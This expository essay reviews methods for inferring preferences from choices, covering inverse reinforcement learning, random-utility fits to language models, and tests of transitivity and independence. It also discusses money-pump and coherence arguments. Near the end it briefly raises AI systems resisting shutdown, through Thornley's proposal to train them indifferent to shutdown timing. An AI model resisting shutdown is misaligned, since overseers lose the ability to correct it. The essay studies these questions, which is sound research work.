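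An observer with a large set must still decide how to use it. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), many algorithms pick an arbitrary member, while others average over the set using a prior. The most popular prior favours some policies over others before the expert has done anything, which makes it a poor starting point for an observer with no other information.

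*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) combines inverse reinforcement learning with revealed preference. The algorithm first checks a consumer's purchases against GARP. It then takes a trial utility function and, for each bundle the consumer bought, finds the cheapest bundle that would give as much utility under that function. If that bundle costs less than the one bought, the trial function can't be right, and the algorithm adjusts it to shrink the difference in cost.

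On simulated consumers whose choices contain no errors, the algorithm recovers the true parameters if it knows the form of the utility function. Most of this success comes from knowing the form. The simulated consumers have Cobb-Douglas utility, which for two goods is xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, so they always spend a share a of their budget on the first good. A single purchase is therefore enough to calculate a. For example, someone who spends $30 out of $100 on the first good has a = 0.3. The algorithm can also fit a flexible neural network that is always concave and increasing, and Grześkiewicz reports that this predicts error-free demand almost perfectly. The purchases involve no lotteries, so these tests are not relevant to the independence axiom.

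### Fitting a utility function to preferences that go in circles

An algorithm that doesn't check the agent's choices for consistency will return a utility function even when the agent doesn't have one. A common method assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and looks for the utility function that makes the observed choices most likely. This works well despite random mistakes. A small neural network trained on pairwise choices can recover the right order even when a tenth of the choices are random. If some of the choices form a loop instead, the network still produces a sensible-looking utility function, in which the options in the loop have similar utilities.

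Suppose an agent always picks pineapple over pears, pears over apples, and apples over pineapple. The best-fitting utility function gives all three fruits the same utility and predicts that each choice is a coin flip. The same function is the best fit for an agent that does choose by flipping a coin, and it fits both agents equally badly, with an average log loss of 0.69 per choice. Only repeating the questions would distinguish the two, because the first agent gives the same answer every time. The first agent may also pay for one swap after another, whereas the coin-flipper will be content with any fruit.

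Choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices doesn't help here, since three different rankings each contradict one. Hodge decomposition loses less information by splitting the agent's choices into a part that some utility function explains and a part that is circular. The choices among the three fruits fall entirely into the circular part.

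## Inferring the preferences of language models

A language model is a convenient agent to study. The observer can ask it thousands of questions for little money, and can start a new conversation for each one so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. People, by contrast, get tired, remember their earlier answers and want to look consistent. However, a model's answers may depend on details that theories of preference don't mention, such as which option is labelled A.

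### Turning forced choices into utilities

Researchers usually describe two outcomes, ask which the model prefers, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and the data are frequencies. Random-utility models explain these frequencies by letting the agent's utilities fluctuate. In the version that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the utility of outcome x takes a new value each time, from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent, then

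P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that best fit the answers.

Suppose σ² is 0.5 for each of three outcomes, x, y and z, which makes the denominator 1. If a model chooses x over y 84 per cent of the time, μ(x) is 1 higher than μ(y). If it also chooses y over z 84 per cent of the time, the fit predicts that it will choose x over z 98 per cent of the time, and the observer can check this prediction.

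The fit assumes that each outcome has one average utility, whatever the alternative and however the question is worded. It can't represent a model that usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x. It also gives every outcome a number, so it can't represent a model that is unable to compare two outcomes. The sizes of the gaps between utilities come from the assumed bell curve. As with a Boltzmann-rational agent, the observer infers how strongly the model prefers x to y from how reliably it picks x over y.

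### One utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to 23 language models. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They normally asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select which pairs to ask about, concentrating on those whose fitted utilities were close.

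| Property | Measure | Trend as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How decisively the model chose, averaged over orders | Rose |
| Transitivity | Chance that three random outcomes form a cycle | Fell below 1% for the largest models |
| Fit of a utility function | Accuracy on choices left out of the fit | Rose |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its outcomes | Shrank |
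| Acting on the utilities | How often the model named its highest-utility option in answer to an open question | Rose above 60% for the largest models |

The result for transitivity is strong, given that choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. But many of the 500 outcomes are so far apart in value that almost any sensible ranking would order them the same way, so the average rate of cycles could be low even if preferences among outcomes of similar value were quite inconsistent.

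The measure of completeness actually measures decisiveness. An agent that is indifferent between most outcomes satisfies the completeness axiom, and an agent that can't compare two outcomes must still answer "A" or "B".

The expected-utility test is the most relevant to independence, because it gives a second measure of the gaps between utilities. If the fitted utilities are right and the model maximises expected utility, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries without stated probabilities, for example by comparing a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with its utilities for particular candidates winning. On these lotteries, models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam tended to have smaller differences between a lottery's utility and its expected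 utility (a correlation of −0.68). A small average difference doesn't rule out violations of independence, though, because an agent that distorts probabilities, like the one Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated, may reveal this in only a few of its choices.

The researchers also predicted the fitted utilities from the model's internal activations, and in larger models this worked almost as well as fitting the choices directly. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't have this kind of evidence. But as in their poker example, calling the internal quantity a preference is still an assumption.

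### Order, wording and the missing neutral option

When two options are close in value, some models persistently give the same answer, "A" or "B", regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o answered "A" whether a car or $3,000 came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders did make the utility functions fit better.

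It could equally reflect incomparability, in which case the model might keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums. Three prices are too few to tell these explanations apart, but testing more closely spaced prices could be enough.

In one study, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. It ranked the countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

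This casts doubt on small differences between countries, which may come from how the model breaks ties. It doesn't fully explain the tenfold rate, because an agent that valued all lives equally would save the larger number whenever the numbers differed. Developers may also have trained the model to say that lives are equal, and forced choices may get around this training. The obvious next test is to offer a neutral answer while varying the numbers of lives.

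Khan and colleagues also changed the format of survey questions given to five models. Changes such as reversing the order of the answers often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels and deliberate typing errors. These findings are compatible, because a correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes can stay high even when answers to questions with closely matched options change.

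So the broad ranking holds, at least within one format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Claims about exact exchange rates, or about the order of nearly equal outcomes, are much less reliable.

### One noisy ranking or several

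Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model lacks transitive preferences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains that an agent may have one ranking and make errors, or its ranking may vary. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger city and the longer-lived isotope.

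Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if an agent usually picks x over y and y over z, it picks x over z at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. The models violated this in nearly every task by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

The condition follows from a single noisy ranking only if every item is equally noisy, which Thurstone's model doesn't require. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The agent picks x over y 92 per cent of the time but x over z only 74 per cent of the time, because z's utility varies so much. So failing the test doesn't refute the kind of fit that Mazeika and colleagues used. Actual cycles do refute it, and Chawla and colleagues found some. One language model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather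 than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model draws one of several rankings each time it answers. A mixture of rankings can produce cyclic preferences, just as majority votes can even when every voter is consistent. In most cases the mixture predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the isotopes.

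The gains for isotopes are a reason to be cautious about reading each ranking as a separate set of values. In the city task, one model put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce the same data. Even if the mixture is right, it differs from an expected multi-utility representation, because whichever ranking comes up decides the choice, even if the others disagree.

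Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes and strengthened or weakened one desirable feature of each in seven steps, then had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A better version should never win less often than a worse one. On average, only 60 per cent of the seven-step win-rate curves met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which lets a model write out its thinking before it answers, did best at 80 per cent. Reasoning raised the full-sized GPT-5.4 from 41 to 59 per cent and its smallest version from 25 to 58. Larger models didn't consistently do better, and the medium version of GPT-5.4 beat the full-sized one with and without reasoning.

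A single small dip makes a curve fail, so these percentages make the preferences look more disordered than they are. The model with the worst score, 10 per cent, had curves among the closest to a steadily rising line. When the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. They mostly respond to the feature in the right direction, but they fail the stricter requirement that one set of numbers should explain every comparison.

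### Rankings that don't carry over

If a model's utilities describe its preferences, they should affect more than its answers to questions about those preferences. Zhou and Ackerman had models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

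The models could have done better, because telling them to try hard produced the preferred work 77 per cent of the time. The prizes also had some effect, since those that funded something harmful made the models' work worse. Perhaps the models gave no weight to a promise that was obviously fictional. But the fitted utilities didn't predict effort, so an observer shouldn't treat them as goals that the model pursues in whatever it does.

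The way a question is asked can also change how a model ranks its options. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 queries to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize, and no utility function fits both kinds of answer.

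Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when models judge on a person's behalf. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that $20 would make up for swapping the first for the second. The models' estimates were too inconsistent in this way for a single utility function to summarise faithfully.

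### Tests of the axioms

In the earliest GARP tests, language models appeared more consistent than people. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains, and its average efficiency index was above 0.997. Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that those tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" made it much less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models were all more consistent than random choice, which is a weak standard. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

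Language models generally satisfy transitivity in tests designed specifically for it. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) found few violations in ten Llama models, and only in versions further trained for conversation.

Independence has had much less attention. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tests all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on several families of models and finds many violations, with fewer among models that reason before answering. Its test of independence is weak, however. The prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model can pass by following that instruction. In the paper's example, the model chooses between a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first lottery stochastically dominates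 the second, so rank-dependent and cautious agents would also pass.

Tak and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because the prompts don't state a goal. When the researchers fitted utility and probability-weighting curves to Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, both curves were close to straight lines. This means the model nearly maximises expected value, and so nearly satisfies independence. But when prompted to express fear, the same model refused almost every gamble.

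Other results suggest that models do not maximize expected utility. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicted models' risky choices, and that the wording of a scenario explained much of the variation in their appetite for risk. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model over the whole probability triangle and found that they resembled neither expected utility nor prospect theory.

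A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that a reasoning model treats a bare gamble as an arithmetic problem but doesn't do so when the gamble is presented as a story. If so, independence may hold in one format and fail in the other. A proper test would use Kahneman and Tversky's design and repeat each question many times without stating a goal. It would also use unfamiliar numbers, since the originals are widely available online.

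### The exploitation argument

Perhaps more capable systems will have to satisfy independence whatever today's models do, because an agent that violates it can lose money for certain. Take an agent that shows the common-ratio effect with Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, here in dollars. The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if an event with a 25 per cent chance occurs.
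2. A trader offers to replace the prize with an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, for a fee of $1. The new ticket gives a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 overall, which the agent prefers, so it pays.
3. If the event doesn't occur, the agent has lost $1.
4. If the event does occur, the agent holds an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The trader now offers a sure $3,000 for another $1. The agent prefers the sure sum, so it pays again. It ends up with the prize on its original ticket, minus $2.

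The agent is worse off in every case than if it had refused to trade. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and turn down the first offer. But suppose it starts with the second ticket. It knows it will swap the gamble for the sure sum if the event occurs, and it doesn't want to, so it may pay the trader in advance to withdraw the offer. It would have done better to keep its money and refuse the swap when it was offered.

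A resolute agent takes the second ticket and, as planned, keeps the gamble if the event occurs. It never suffers a sure loss, yet it violates independence. Machina defended this kind of behaviour in 1989, arguing that an agent that has already run a 75 per cent risk of getting nothing needn't act as if that risk had never existed. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects it because the choice then depends on events that can no longer happen. Their dispute is about what is rational. As a prediction of behaviour, the exploitation argument shows only that an agent under pressure to avoid sure losses must either satisfy independence or remember its plans and keep to them.

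A resolute agent that keeps the gamble would have taken the sure $3,000 if it had been offered the same choice without an earlier commitment. An observer who resets a model before each question sees only choices made without earlier commitments, and these may be a poor guide to a system that remembers its commitments while carrying out long tasks.

What counts as an outcome also matters. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that Allais's pattern can satisfy independence if outcomes include what the agent might have had. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is then worse than simply getting nothing. But the observer then has many more utilities to measure.

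### Are there coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that, contrary to what writers on AI safety have often said, no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid following a strategy worse than another available one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, contains nothing about agents losing anything. Money pumps are separate arguments for individual axioms, and they depend on further assumptions that one can doubt.

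Thornley mainly argues against completeness. Suppose Marianne can't compare a pineapple with a 70 per cent chance of bread. She might swap the pineapple for the gamble, then swap the gamble for a slightly bruised pineapple, which she can't compare with the gamble either. She would end up with something worse than she started with. But she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

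Some critics replied that the dispute is mostly about a word, since money-pump arguments and a representation theorem can together give the familiar conclusion. John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more substantial objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when every member agrees. The committee can often make all its members better off by committing in advance to accept certain trades at random, for example by flipping a coin to choose between apples and oranges. An agent that makes enough of these commitments ends up acting as though its preferences were complete.

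This seems right about agents that can foresee their trades and bind themselves. But the argument can't support independence, because it assumes that each member judges random commitments by their expected utility. Lederman's consumer, who has no preference for the coin flip, would see no reason to commit. Developers may also want to keep preferences incomplete. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, in the hope that they won't resist shutdown.

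*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, rejects expected utility as the standard for AI systems. It argues that rational agents needn't comply with the theory, partly because some values may have no common scale, and that the theory doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable. Andrews, who is much more sympathetic to the axioms, agrees on the last point, because a model could satisfy all of them with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Such a system might properly rank the same two options differently in different roles.

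### What the observer may assume

An observer can reasonably start by assuming that a capable model ranks very different outcomes roughly transitively within a fixed role, format and reasoning setting. Before drawing conclusions about close options, the observer should offer a neutral answer and swap the order of the options. Completeness isn't a safe assumption, because forced choices conceal incompleteness. The exploitation argument doesn't justify assuming independence either. Andrews describes how Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper built bets and trades that extract money from language models, so training hasn't yet removed even the simpler inconsistencies.

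Andrews proposes penalising models in training for violating the axioms, which doesn't require humans to judge the answers. If a developer did this for independence, an observer would have a much better reason to assume that the model satisfies it, at least for questions like those used in training.

Until then, the observer can take advantage of how easy it is to question a language model. For people, the linear core is mostly a theoretical object, because finding it takes so many questions. With a language model, an observer can test a few thousand mixtures in an afternoon, discard every comparison that reverses, and fit a set of utility functions to the rest.
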